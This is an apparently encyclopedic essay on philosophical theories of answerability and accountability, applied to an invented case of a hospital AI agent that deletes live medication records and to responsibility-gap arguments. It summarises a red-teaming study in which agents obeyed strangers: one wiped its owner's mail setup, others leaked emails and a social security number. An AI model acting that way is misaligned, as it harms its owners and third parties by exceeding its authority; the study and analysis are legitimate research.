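# Answerability and Accountability When Autonomous AI Agents Cause Serious Harm

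## What do answerability and accountability mean?

When people ask who is responsible for a disaster, they may want someone to explain and defend the conduct that led to it, or they may want someone to take the blame or the punishment. Philosophers often call the first kind of responsibility answerability and the second accountability. A careless driver is responsible in both ways, and in everyday life people seldom have much need to distinguish them. The distinction matters more for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each action, because an agent can do serious harm while nobody is directing it.

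In an invented case, a developer sells a hospital an AI agent that looks after computer systems. One evening the hospital's IT manager tells the agent to free some disk space and goes home. Over the next few hours, the agent compares files across the servers and finds two sets of medication records that look almost identical. It classifies the live set as duplicates and deletes it. The software on the wards falls back on the older set, which lacks a change that a doctor made to one patient's prescription that week. A nurse gives the dose shown on the screen, and the patient dies.

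Someone is answerable for what was done if others can properly demand that they give the reasons for it, and accountable if they are open to blame, punishment or another sanction for it. The patient's family wants both an explanation of why the harm happened and someone to bear the consequences, but the hospital could provide one without the other. It could dismiss the manager without explaining anything, or give the family a full and candid account without penalizing anyone.

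A "why" question can ask for two kinds of reason. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, in *I'll Bet You Think This Blame Is About You* (2018), compares asking someone why she has a headache with asking her why she believes the butler did it. A good answer about the headache gives an explanatory reason, the cause that accounts for it. A good answer about the butler makes a case against him by giving justifying reasons, such as his motives and his access to the house. A justifying reason is a consideration that the person herself took to count in favour of what she believed or did. It can be a bad reason, as long as she believed or acted on the basis of it.

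An engineer might tell the family that the two sets of records had matching file names and that the agent ignored the dates when it compared them. That could fully explain what caused the deletion. The family could still fairly complain that nobody had answered them, because nobody had told them why anyone thought it acceptable to let software delete hospital files overnight.

### Watson's two faces of responsibility

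Much of the modern discussion starts from "Two Faces of Responsibility", a 1996 paper by the American philosopher Gary Watson. Its two faces are not quite the pair just described. Watson was replying to Susan Wolf, who had criticised theories that hold people responsible for whatever comes from their "real selves", roughly their own values. According to Hieronymi, Wolf objected that such theories miss the depth and force of moral criticism and overlook how unfair it is to blame someone who lacked the ability to become a better self.

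Watson accepted the point about fairness but denied that it applies to everything we call responsibility. He distinguished two faces of responsibility, attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to someone when it belongs to them in a way that shows something about their character or values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility*, Watson thought judgments of attributability were far from superficial because they can reveal a person's basic evaluative outlook. Accountability involves a social setting in which people demand certain conduct of one another and respond adversely when they do not get it.

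Watson's own example is a vicious criminal who suffered an abusive childhood. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, explains why Watson expects readers to feel torn about this man. The crime is attributable to him because his cruelty expresses what he stands for, as an animal's violence could not. But many people who learn of his childhood begin to pity him and suspect that they would have turned out no better. Their doubt is about accountability, or whether he deserves resentment and punishment for his cruelty.

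Fairness matters to accountability but not to attributability because accountability involves sanctions. A sanction is a burden that people impose on someone because of a wrong, and it can be anything from expressed resentment to prison. Judging that a man is cruel, by contrast, is holding a belief about him, and beliefs are assessed by the evidence. Watson's principle, which Hieronymi quotes, is that imposing sanctions on people is unfair "unless they have a reasonable opportunity to avoid incurring them." Elsewhere, Hieronymi (2019) explains that being morally responsible exposes a person to demands and sanctions, which are fair only if the person had an adequate opportunity to avoid them. Anything that removes this opportunity therefore threatens accountability, but may not affect attributability.

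Hieronymi treats how much opportunity is adequate as a practical question, to be settled by considering everyone's competing interests. A student will not escape a penalty for late work by arguing that the laws of physics determined the lateness. In the hospital case, it would matter whether the agent gave the manager a list of files before deleting them. If it did and he never opened the list, he had an easy way to avoid both the death and any reprimand for it. If the product offered no such list and gave no warning, the case for a reprimand is weaker, regardless of how diligent he is in general.

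Hieronymi would also count fewer responses as sanctions than Watson did. Nobody can resent at will, any more than they can believe at will, and she thinks it is a mistake to treat resentment as a consequence that one person chooses to impose on another. This seems right about the feeling, but expressing it to the manager or recording it in his personnel file is an ordinary action, and we can ask whether that action is fair, just as we can with a fine.

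Answerability has no settled place in Watson's scheme. In explaining attributability, Tognazzini says that people are answerable for acts that express what they are about, which puts answerability on the first face, attributability. David Shoemaker has since argued that answerability is a third kind of responsibility. The philosopher of criminal law Antony Duff, in *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* (2019), places it within what Watson calls accountability, as a question to settle before liability.

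### Duff on answering and being liable

The clearest statement of that view is an example in Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009). A car owner comes home to find the car badly damaged, and a driver admits hitting it. A sensible owner would not blame the driver straight away, but would expect an explanation and could criticise the driver for shrugging and walking off. At this stage the driver is answerable. Whether the driver is also liable, which for Duff means open to blame or criminal conviction, depends on the explanation.

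A driver who hits a parked car can avert blame with two sorts of answer. One is a justification, such as that a small boy ran into the road and hitting the car was the only way to miss him. The other is an excuse, such as that the steering failed without warning in a conscientiously maintained car. With an excuse, the driver concedes that there was no good reason to hit the parked car but denies being at fault. In giving either answer, the driver admits doing the damage and owing the owner an answer for it. Someone who says instead that Jones was driving, or that an unforeseeable fit had left them unconscious at the wheel, denies having anything to answer for.

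Duff holds that a person can be liable only for something they are answerable for, and that answerability creates a presumption of liability. The person can defeat that presumption with an answer, but the answer must be good enough. For example, swerving to avoid a snail does not justify wrecking a car, and failed steering does not excuse a driver who skipped the maintenance checks. Duff finds the same structure in a criminal trial. The prosecution must first prove that the defendant committed the offence, for instance that he wounded someone intentionally or recklessly. Only then does he have something to answer for, and he can still escape conviction by pleading self-defence or duress.

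Justification also depends on the reasons the person acted on at the time. Gardner (2003) argues in *The Mark of Responsibility* that an act is justified only if some of the reasons for it were not defeated by reasons against it, and the person acted on at least some of those undefeated reasons. If the deletion in the hospital had happened to destroy a virus that nobody knew about, the manager could not cite the virus as a justification.

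Fault is harmful or wrongful conduct with neither justification nor excuse. Smith uses the word in much this way in *Gary Watson*, a paper on Watson's debt to P. F. Strawson, and adds that a rational person's resentment fades when they learn of a justification or an excuse. Philosophers also distinguish excuses from exemptions, using Watson's terms. Others can still demand decent conduct from an excused person, who did not flout that demand on this occasion. They cannot reasonably make the demand of an exempt person, such as a very young child.

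The IT manager can now reply to the family in several ways. He might try to justify his decision by saying that the servers were hours from filling up, which would have shut down every ward, and that he judged the risk worth taking. He might offer the excuse that the developer's manual promised the agent could not touch clinical records. That is a fairly good excuse if the promise was clear and he had no cause to doubt it. If he can say only that he was in a hurry and did not look, he has answered the family but is still at fault. Dismissing him before he has replied would skip the stage of hearing his answer.

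In *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005), Duff also insists that responsibility is a relation in which a person is responsible to somebody for something, within a practice that gives that somebody the right to ask. A philosopher answers to other philosophers for her philosophical beliefs and to her partner for being unreasonably irritable, but to a criminal court for neither. The manager may have to answer to his employer for how he ran the servers and to the family for the death, and answering to one does not release him from answering to the other.

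### Control and knowledge

Blame usually requires that a person had some control over what they did and some knowledge of what they were doing, two conditions that Tognazzini traces back to Aristotle. Duff illustrates both with a guest who breaks a Ming vase in a hallway. The guest lacked control if a child rushing down the hall knocked them into the vase, and lacked knowledge if someone had just put the vase behind a door that the guest then opened. In either case, the guest caused the breakage but is not to blame for it.

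The knowledge condition covers what a person could reasonably have been expected to know as well as what they actually knew, so a negligent guest is morally to blame even if they were unaware. Criminal law is often more lenient. In English law, for example, a conviction for criminal damage requires intention or recklessness, so carelessness alone is not enough.

Duff gives two familiar arguments for conditions of this kind. The first is that the state imposes punishment by force and the burden is heavy, so people who value freedom should want everyone to have a fair chance of avoiding it. This is close to Watson's thought about opportunity. The second is that conviction condemns the defendant as a wrongdoer, which is unjust if the defendant did no culpable wrong, even if the penalty is trivial. English law has at times ignored both arguments, as when it allowed a man to be convicted of being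 drunk on a highway to which the police had carried him.

Control is the harder of the two conditions to define. On a very strict reading, people control only what depends wholly on them, so hardly anyone controls the results of anything. On a loose reading, they control any result that would not have happened had they acted differently. Duff rejects the strict reading and points out that the loose one applies very widely. The manager has control in the loose sense, since the records would have survived had he never given the instruction. So does the developer, who could have declined to sell the agent. Whether control in this loose sense can support blame is a large part of the dispute over a "responsibility gap", a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but nobody is.

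Duff also considers an objection about knowledge. Answering for an action normally means giving one's reasons for it, but someone who damages property without realising it had no reasons for doing so, and therefore seems to have nothing to answer for. Duff replies that this person still did something there was good reason not to do and should apologise for it, which need not involve admitting guilt. He is inclined to treat knowledge as a condition of liability but not of answerability. The manager did not know that the agent was deleting live medication records, so he had no reasons for deleting them. He can still give his reasons for issuing the instruction and for leaving the agent to carry it out alone.

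Liability to compensate, meaning a duty to pay for damage, need not imply blame. In a similar vase story of Tognazzini's, a party guest faces a host who wants to know whom to blame, and perhaps also who will pay. Duff notes that civil cases may concern who should bear the cost of a harm, and that people can argue about how far the decision should depend on who was responsible for it. In Hieronymi's parallel, someone who hosts a dinner party has to clean the kitchen afterwards, but not as a sanction for having held the party. The hospital's insurer could pay the family a large sum without anyone having answered for the death or taken the blame for it.

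### The wider sense of "accountability"

Law and government use the word "accountability" more broadly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that when eighteenth- and nineteenth-century thinkers discussed responsibility at all, they did so in connection with representative government, and that free will became the focus only in the twentieth century. Scholars of public administration still work in the political tradition. Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court, that can question the actor and pass judgment. The actor may then face consequences. Andreas Schedler likewise divides political accountability into answerability and enforcement.

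In the administrative usage, answerability is a component of accountability, whereas philosophers who use the narrow sense treat the two as parallel concepts. Most AI policy texts follow the administrative usage, often without saying so, and the difference can mislead readers. A rule that makes hospitals "accountable" for their AI agents might require only that they hold an inquiry, publish the findings and accept a regulator's verdict. A hospital could comply fully with such a rule after a patient's death, and the family might still find nobody they could fairly blame.

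## Are they two kinds of responsibility or one?

Philosophers who treat answerability and accountability as two kinds of responsibility mean that they have different conditions, so someone could meet the conditions for one but not the other. The hospital could provide an explanation without a penalty, or a penalty without an explanation, even if there is only one kind of responsibility. The IT manager might be responsible for the death in a single way, and the family could respond by questioning him, resenting him or both. Most adults can meet both sets of conditions, so the disagreement matters more for people with unusual abilities. It would also matter for an AI agent that had only some of the relevant abilities.

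### George, Martha and the carnations

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, David Shoemaker (2011) argued for three kinds of responsibility, adding answerability to Watson's pair. He criticized theories that draw on T. M. Scanlon, in which being responsible for something means being open to a demand to justify it.

Shoemaker separates attributability from answerability by imagining a mother who judges her serial-killer son worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Her care reveals something deep about her, but in his view she has no reasons for it, so asking her to justify it would be pointless. He separates answerability from accountability with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In Anniversary, Martha hints every year at the present she would like, but George misses the hints and brings her carnations, her least favorite flowers, until she gives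 up hinting. In Cheating, she finds proof that George has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him.

George's affairs break a demand that defines the marriage, whereas the carnations disappoint Martha's hopes for it. Shoemaker concludes that George is answerable for the carnations, so Martha can ask what he was thinking and lower her opinion of him, but that he is accountable only for the affairs. In the 2011 paper, holding someone to account means sanctioning them by expressing anger, shaming them in public or doing something worse.

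Angela Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, agrees that the two failings call for very different reactions but finds only one kind of responsibility in the stories. In both, George's conduct reflects his judgement about what matters, and he is answerable for it. The affairs are just much worse. Smith then rewrites Anniversary so that Martha asks George, with obvious resentment, why he bothers when she doesn't like carnations. Martha now blames him openly, but his conduct is the same, so her blame cannot have changed what kind of responsibility he bears.

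Smith is right that a reaction cannot create the responsibility it responds to. Shoemaker has a partial defence, because he also defines accountability by the kind of demand the wrongdoer violated, and he could say that the angrier Martha is overreacting to a disappointed hope. A more serious problem is that George has all the abilities of a normal adult in both stories, so comparing the stories cannot show whether answerability and accountability require different abilities.

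Meyer (2016), in *Flavors of Responsibility*, gives up the George example but defends the distinction with a case much like Duff's driver, in which a stranger smashes a car window to save a kitten from dying in the heat. The stranger has to answer for the window, but nobody would think of punishing them. Smith can accept this because she holds that being answerable for something exposes a person to criticism only if it violates a moral norm, and breaking this window did not. She denies that anyone could be answerable for a real wrong without being open to blame.

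### Smith's single kind

For Smith, a person is responsible for something if it makes sense, in principle, to demand that they justify it. The demand makes sense for anything that reflects the person's evaluative judgements (their view of what counts as a reason for what), even if they never put that view into words, but not for things like their height or heartbeat. On this view, accountability is just answerability for breaking a specific obligation to others. How harshly a critic should respond depends on the seriousness of the wrong, the critic's relationship to the wrongdoer, and perhaps the critic's own moral standing.

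This account covers much more than deliberate choices. In an earlier example of Smith's, which Meyer retells, Smith forgets a close friend's birthday. She never decided to forget it, but people hold one another responsible for such lapses because what we forget tends to reflect how much we care about it. The hospital's IT manager may never have wondered which files the agent would delete. Smith could still ask him to answer for failing to wonder, on the grounds that someone who cared about patients' records as he should would have done so.

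Smith does not think attributability is a form of responsibility. Suppose someone calls Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend in hospital, then learns that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and takes it back. The disorder explains Joe's conduct very well and shows a good deal about what he is like to deal with, which seems to be all Shoemaker's attributability requires. Smith argues that the critic still withdraws the charge because Joe is not answerable for what the disorder makes him do. She is less confident about the killer's mother. She suspects that years of shared history give the mother reasons to care, since a woman who had given the boy up at birth would presumably not feel the same, but she admits she cannot prove it.

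### Psychopaths

Psychopaths are a better test than George because they seem to have some of the abilities that responsibility requires and to lack others. According to Meyer, Shoemaker judged in 2011 that psychopaths are responsible in two of three ways. Their acts are attributable to them because the acts reflect their commitments, however shallow. They are answerable for their acts insofar as those commitments rest on reasons they could give. They are not accountable, because they do not grasp the basic demand to be sensitive to other people's interests.

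Shoemaker rebuilt the theory around such abilities in his 2015 book *Responsibility from the Margins*, which he summarises in *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins* (2018). Attributability concerns a person's character, meaning their cares and commitments, and the fitting emotions are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns the quality of their judgement about reasons, and the fitting emotions are regret and pride. Accountability concerns their regard for other people, and the fitting emotions are anger and gratitude.

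Each kind of responsibility requires a different capacity. To be answerable for an act, a person must have access to some reason against it, even if they can list reasons in favour, because asking why they did it implicitly includes asking why they did not refrain. Accountability requires empathy. Anger, as Shoemaker understands it, demands that offenders acknowledge what they did, and that demand is misplaced if they are incapable of taking other people seriously. He thinks any of the three kinds can occur without the others. Many adults with mild intellectual disabilities, for instance, are accountable without being answerable, because they can feel what they have done to someone although their capacity for evaluative judgement is impaired.

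Psychopaths fit this scheme less neatly than they did in 2011. Meyer quotes the 2015 book as conceding that psychopaths can weigh reasons in many areas of life but have trouble seeing another person's pain as a reason to hold back. They therefore have trouble saying why they hurt someone instead of leaving them alone, so their answerability for those acts is doubtful too. The 2018 summary still describes psychopaths as answerable but not accountable, because of the judgements they can make. But for the acts that matter most morally, the same deficit threatens both kinds of responsibility, roughly as Smith would predict.

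Talbert (2016), in a review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, disputes the link between anger and communication. People are angry with the dead, and with committed Mafiosi whom no reproach will ever move, and their anger does not seem misplaced. Shoemaker could reply that a Mafioso has a dormant capacity for empathy. Talbert suspects instead that one form of anger responds to unjustifiable cruelty by another intelligent being, whether or not that being could take part in a moral conversation. If so, people can fittingly blame psychopaths, and empathy is necessary for reproach to succeed but not for all blame. Bennett (2019), in *Shoemaker on sentiments and quality of will*, objects more generally that it is unclear what the argument for a three-part theory is. If it rests on empirical claims about how human emotions divide up, he thinks Shoemaker has not established them.

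### Answering without deserving to suffer

Derk Pereboom argues that people lack the kind of free will they would need to deserve blame or punishment simply because of what they did, apart from any good that blaming or punishing them might do. Philosophers call this kind of deserving basic desert. Pereboom would keep much of the practice of holding people responsible without basic desert, and he calls what he keeps answerability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he, Smith and Shoemaker all use that word differently.

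In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom (2022) justify the remaining practice on the grounds that it can protect people, reconcile them with one another and form their moral character. *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, a commentary on Pereboom's work, describes how blame would then involve asking wrongdoers to explain their reasoning, telling them that what they did was wrong, and asking them to try to get rid of the disposition that led to it.

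*Accountability, Answerability and Freedom* (2016) explains that moral formation in this sense requires the wrongdoer to understand the moral reasons better and change because of them, so a drop in bad behaviour alone doesn't count. A person must therefore be able to respond to reasons to be answerable, and Pereboom thinks this ability is also enough. The IT manager is answerable if he can understand why it was reckless to leave an agent deleting hospital files overnight, and can run the servers differently as a result.

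The same paper objects that this practice is not as gentle as it sounds. Moral criticism aims to make people realise that they have done wrong, and Pereboom himself admits that the realisation hurts. Critics cannot easily say that they merely foresee the pain, since someone who acknowledged a serious wrong without remorse or even sadness would hardly have taken it in. I find nothing in Pereboom's aims that

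 would spare the manager that pain. Giving up desert does remove the idea that his suffering would be good in itself, and with it one reason for making him suffer more than understanding requires.

In *It's (almost) all about desert*, Rudy-Hiller argues that disagreement about deserved harm also makes the dispute over how many kinds of responsibility there are look so hard to resolve. Those he calls retributivists think a theory of responsibility must explain how wrongdoers come to deserve harm, so they tend to recognise only one kind, or only one that really matters. His "Strawsonians", named after P. F. Strawson, study resentment, gratitude and the other reactions of ordinary relationships, and deny that these are punishments. Rudy-Hiller thinks it would be astonishing if so many different reactions all had the same conditions, so Strawsonians need not worry about how many kinds of responsibility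 there are.

This explains Pereboom's disagreement with retributivists better than it explains Smith's with Shoemaker, since Rudy-Hiller counts both Smith and Shoemaker as Strawsonians. Rudy-Hiller expects their debate to continue but become less heated. His distinction also separates two things that accountability covers, the family's resentment and a prison sentence. The family could appropriately resent the manager even if nobody had the authority to make him suffer.

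### What each view implies for the hospital's agent

Suppose the hospital's AI agent weighed the disk space it would gain against the risk of losing something important, and would have kept the files if it had rated the risk higher. Suppose also that it has nothing like empathy. On Shoemaker's theory, it might be answerable for a poor judgement without being accountable for the death. The family could sensibly criticise its reasoning, but anger at the agent would be misplaced. But the difficulty about psychopaths returns here. If harm to patients never counted for the agent as a reason against deleting files, it could be answerable for misjudging which files were duplicates but not for disregarding the patient. And if it has no cares or commitments, it has no character to attribute the deletion to.

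Smith's theory rules out this split verdict. If the deletion reflected no evaluative judgement of the agent's own, it makes no sense to ask the agent for a justification or to blame it morally. *Answerability without Answers* (Hubbs 2013), which defends Smith's approach, gives the example of a puppy that destroys a couch. The owner may feel angry, scold the puppy and train it, but cannot sensibly ask it to justify itself. If the deletion did reflect the agent's own judgement that the records were not worth checking, the agent is answerable for a serious wrong and therefore open to blame. On Smith's theory, a developer could not consistently claim that its product can answer for its actions but cannot be blamed for them.

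Hubbs argues that people can be answerable for an attitude even when they have no answer to give, because the question "Why?" still applies to them and the honest reply is that there was no good reason. So silence alone would not put the agent in the puppy's position. On Smith's view, the agent escapes blame only if the question does not apply to it.

Pereboom holds that nobody deserves punishment in the basic sense for any death, so it matters little to him that nobody deserves it for this patient's death. It would matter much more if no one learned from the death, or if the hospital left other patients exposed to the same danger. Engineers could protect those patients by retraining the agent to delete less, but this would be moral formation only if the agent came to understand why the deletion was wrong and changed for that reason. The manager and the engineers can change in that way, whether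 or not the agent can.

### What depends on the choice

An AI agent could owe reasons for a wrong and yet be exempt from blame on Shoemaker's theory, but not on Smith's. People with different views of desert will also disagree about whether it is a serious loss when nobody deserves punishment for a harm. A retributivist will think that something important is missing even after a full explanation, an apology and a change of practice, while Pereboom will ask what further good punishment would do.

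All these views allow that someone may have to answer for a death that nobody is to blame for. Smith allows this as readily as Shoemaker does, because the person who answers may have a justification or an excuse. Choosing between the views also makes little difference to the family's claims on the people involved. The manager and the developer's engineers have the abilities that all three philosophers require, so the family can ask them for their reasons and criticise bad ones.

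Deciding whether there are one or two kinds of moral responsibility also does not settle what a court may do. Smith concedes that legal punishment may have further conditions, which she assigns to legal responsibility. Someone who accepts her theory can therefore hold that the manager is morally to blame for the death but that it would be wrong to convict him of a crime. Who should compensate the family is a separate question. So is whether an AI agent's stated reasons actually produced its behaviour, which investigators would have to settle by examining the agent.

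## Which of the two goes missing when an AI agent causes harm?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would do harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. People normally decide who is responsible for a machine by asking who controlled it. The manufacturer describes in the manual how the machine behaves, and an operator who follows the manual takes over control. Someone who lights a candle is responsible if it burns a house down, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody who lights a candle expects that.

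A machine that learns in use does not fit this arrangement, because its behaviour keeps changing after the manufacturer sells it. Matthias imagines a lift that learns a building's traffic by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted that particular wait. Better engineering would not have removed all such errors, because the lift learns by making them.

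Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and they could not predict what the aircraft would choose, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer is responsible when a weapon misses its target, as with a stray artillery shell. But once the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders no longer determine whom it kills. That leaves the machine, which Sparrow thinks nobody could punish because it cannot suffer in a way that would move us as human suffering does.

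Put together and applied to AI agents, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what brought it about and could have foreseen it.
2. The people who built the AI agent could neither control nor foresee the act that did the harm.
3. Nor could anyone else, including the people who put the agent to work.
4. The agent is not responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
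5. Someone ought to be responsible for the harm.
6. So there is a responsibility gap.

The fifth premise is easy to overlook, but it needs its own argument. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, points out that nobody sees a responsibility gap when a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, even if the owner wants someone to blame. Sparrow supports the premise by arguing that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone taking responsibility for their deaths.

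The premises about foresight are weaker than they look. Although the hospital's IT manager could not have named the files that the agent would delete, both he and the developer could have foreseen that software with permission to delete files would sometimes delete the wrong ones. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning. Sceptics who deny that there is any gap rely heavily on this general kind of foresight. But even if all five premises are true, it is not obvious which kind of responsibility they show is missing.

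### What lack of control rules out

The argument directly supports an accountability gap. As Watson held, sanctions are fair only if people had a reasonable opportunity to avoid them. Someone who could neither control nor foresee a harm had no such opportunity.

Matthias's argument is weaker for answerability. He first defines a responsible person as either someone who should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or someone whom others can rightly resent, censure or praise. He then makes control a condition of responsibility in general, on grounds of justice. Justice is a good reason not to punish people for what they could not control, but a much weaker reason not to question them about it. In Duff's example, a driver whose steering failed had no control over the car but still owed its owner an answer.

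Duff does let a complete loss of control, such as an unforeseeable fit, cancel answerability, but the hospital's manager was in no such condition. To get from his lack of control over the agent to an answerability gap, the argument needs something more, such as this:

7. The family can properly demand the reasons for the deletion itself, and nobody can give them.

Matthias partly supports the second half. Engineers can read the rules in an old-fashioned expert system and correct them one by one. A neural network has no such list of rules because it stores what it has learned across many numerical weights, so engineers have to run test cases and infer what it has learned from the output. If the hospital's agent is opaque in this way, perhaps nobody can say why it treated the live records as duplicates.

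Even so, the gap would cover only the deletion. The manager can say why he left a neural network in charge of the servers overnight without understanding how it works. And if the agent never had any reasons that could justify the deletion, the family may not be missing any. They would be missing an explanation of what caused it, as they might after a burst pipe, and could demand reasons only from the people who relied on the agent.

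In Sparrow's own example, an explanation is available but accountability is missing. He stipulates that the aircraft had reasons for the bombing. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may have wanted to avenge other robots. He also says that the dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. An investigator could tell the relatives why the aircraft dropped the bomb, and there would still be nobody to punish. Sparrow excludes the machine only because he takes moral responsibility to mean being fit for blame or praise, and so for punishment or reward. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, whom it is wrong to punish because they do not grasp the moral meaning of killing, even though they can often say why they fired.

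### Retribution, and four gaps instead of one

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, focuses on punishment. As robots do more of the harm that people used to do, victims and the public will still look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. The robots will not deserve to, and often no human will either. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap and thinks it will be harder to close than gaps in legal liability.

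A retribution gap is an accountability gap limited to deserved punishment, plus a prediction that people will want retribution. Da Silva separates the two ideas because a frustrated wish for retribution does not show that anyone ought to have been responsible. Pereboom would add that no wrongdoer, human or robot, could ever satisfy that wish. The wish still matters in practice because it can lead people to settle for a scapegoat. In the hospital, that would probably be the IT manager, who gave the last instruction and has the least power.

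Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that writers since Matthias have focused too much on blame and on machines that learn. They describe four gaps, all of which can arise even with systems that don't learn, because large organisations already spread decisions over so many people that it is hard to say who made them.

Their culpability gap is an accountability gap. In their example, an automated car crashes after a driver, a manufacturer, several software firms and a regulator have all influenced how it drives. The crash was avoidable, but each of them has a legitimate excuse, because none of them could have predicted or prevented it alone.

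What they call moral accountability is close to answerability. It is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others, including when nobody is looking for a culprit. The gap opens when AI leaves people unable to do this, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic system and cannot tell a patient how it reached the diagnosis. This example conflates two things the doctor might lack, an explanation of what caused the system's output and a good reason for trusting it. She lacks the explanation, but she may have a good reason for trust, such as the system's long record of correct diagnoses. If she never looked at its record, she can still answer the patient, though badly.

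Public accountability is the same duty when officials owe it to a forum such as a parliament or a court. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take this definition from Bovens, so it includes the possibility of facing consequences. A gap in public accountability can therefore be a gap in answerability, in accountability or in both. They mention American states that hired private contractors to build software for allocating welfare benefits. When the software made mistakes, some contractors could not or would not say why.

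Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm. A gap in it exists when the people who design or use AI do not realise they have this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. This gap is distinct from both an answerability gap and an accountability gap. If the developer's engineers assumed that protecting patient records was the hospital's job, and the hospital assumed it was the developer's, the gap existed before anyone switched the agent on. It made the death more likely, and the family can ask both parties specific questions about it.

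Da Silva doubts that these four gaps belong together, because they have different causes and remedies. A rule that requires explainable AI might improve public accountability but still leave nobody to blame. He adds that anyone who believes in several forms of responsibility cannot rule out one gap by ruling out another.

### Four versions of the hospital death

Small changes to the hospital case can remove the reasons, the fair target of a sanction, or both. In the table, reasons are available if someone can say what they or the agent thought counted in favour of the conduct that led to the death, even if those reasons were bad.

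| | Someone is a fair target of sanction | Nobody is a fair target of sanction |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can give the reasons** | The agent showed the manager a list of files and a warning that some might be live. He approved it unread because he wanted to go home, and he admits this. There is no gap. | The developer had tested the agent on thousands of copied hospital records without one wrong deletion, and the manager followed an approved procedure. Both can say why they thought the risk acceptable. There is at most an accountability gap. |
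| **Nobody can give the reasons** | A director at the developer knew that the agent sometimes deleted live files and approved its sale. The director has since died and left no record of why. A regulator can still fairly fine the company. There is an answerability gap. | Agents from three suppliers passed the task among themselves in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Nobody decided that the last of them could delete records, and nobody can reconstruct why it did. There may be both gaps. |

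Matthias and Sparrow argue that harm by autonomous machines belongs in the right-hand column, but their premises about control don't determine which row it belongs in. Even Smith, who recognizes only one kind of responsibility, can accept the top right cell. That cell contains a gap only if someone ought to be responsible. A person who sees the death as a rare accident in a well-run hospital will say that nothing is missing.

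The bottom right cell is the hardest to fill. Each supplier can say why it sold its agent, and the hospital can say why it bought all three, but nobody can give a reason for letting the last agent delete records, because nobody considered it. The row can therefore depend on which question is asked. Families who ask why the software did what it did will find reasons missing far more often than families who ask why anyone let it.

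### Agents that obeyed strangers

In the hospital case, the person who instructed the agent was entitled to do so. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested what happens when other people can give instructions too. They set up six AI agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, long-term memory and the controls of a computer. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, a chat channel and a human owner who administered it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

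In the best-known failure, a researcher named Natalie asked the agent Ash, which she did not own, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then let slip that a secret existed, and she told it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash checked with her. Ash then wiped the mail software's setup on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner, Chris, had to reinstall everything by hand.

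Ash's reset did not touch the mailbox held by the email provider, where Chris found the supposedly deleted message. Shapira and colleagues later describe Ash as having deleted the owner's "entire mail server", which overstates the damage. The day after the reset, Ash published a long post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, defending what it had done.

The paper lists five candidates for fault: Natalie, Ash, Chris for not setting up access controls, the developers of OpenClaw for giving the agent unrestricted use of its computer, and the company that trained the model. Shapira and colleagues leave the choice open and say that no single human can reasonably claim responsibility for some of the outcomes they saw. That seems too pessimistic in this case. Outside an experiment, a stranger who twice approved wiping someone else's email after hearing it called a nuclear option would be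 an obvious person to blame. Natalie, Chris and both sets of developers could also give their reasons, so the difficulty is dividing the fault among them rather than finding someone to question.

In other cases, the owner has even fewer of the reasons for what the agent did. A second researcher, Aditya, told Ash that he was short of time and got it to send him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number when asked directly, but passed on the complete email that contained it. If a stranger had talked the hospital's agent into deleting the records in this way, the manager would have had no reasons for the instruction, because he never gave it. He could answer only for leaving the agent open to strangers, and the stranger, who would have the rest of the reasons, might be untraceable.

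Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples, so their experiment shows that such failures can happen but does not estimate how often they do. The agents did refuse some requests, including one to forge the sender's address on an email. Humans prompted most of what the agents did, so the study provides little evidence about harm that an agent does after hours of working alone.

### A theorem about shares of responsibility

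Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical argument that in some mixed groups of humans and AI agents, no assignment of responsibility can be legitimate. They represent responsibility for a type of outcome as shares, which the humans and the AI agents in the group can both hold, and they lay down four axioms:

1. Attributability: only someone whose action made a causal difference to the outcome can have a share. (Watson's attributability, by contrast, concerns what an act shows about a person.)
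2. Foreseeability bound: nobody's share can be larger than the probability they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they were about to do.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one share must reach some minimum size.
4. Completeness: the shares must add up to exactly 1.

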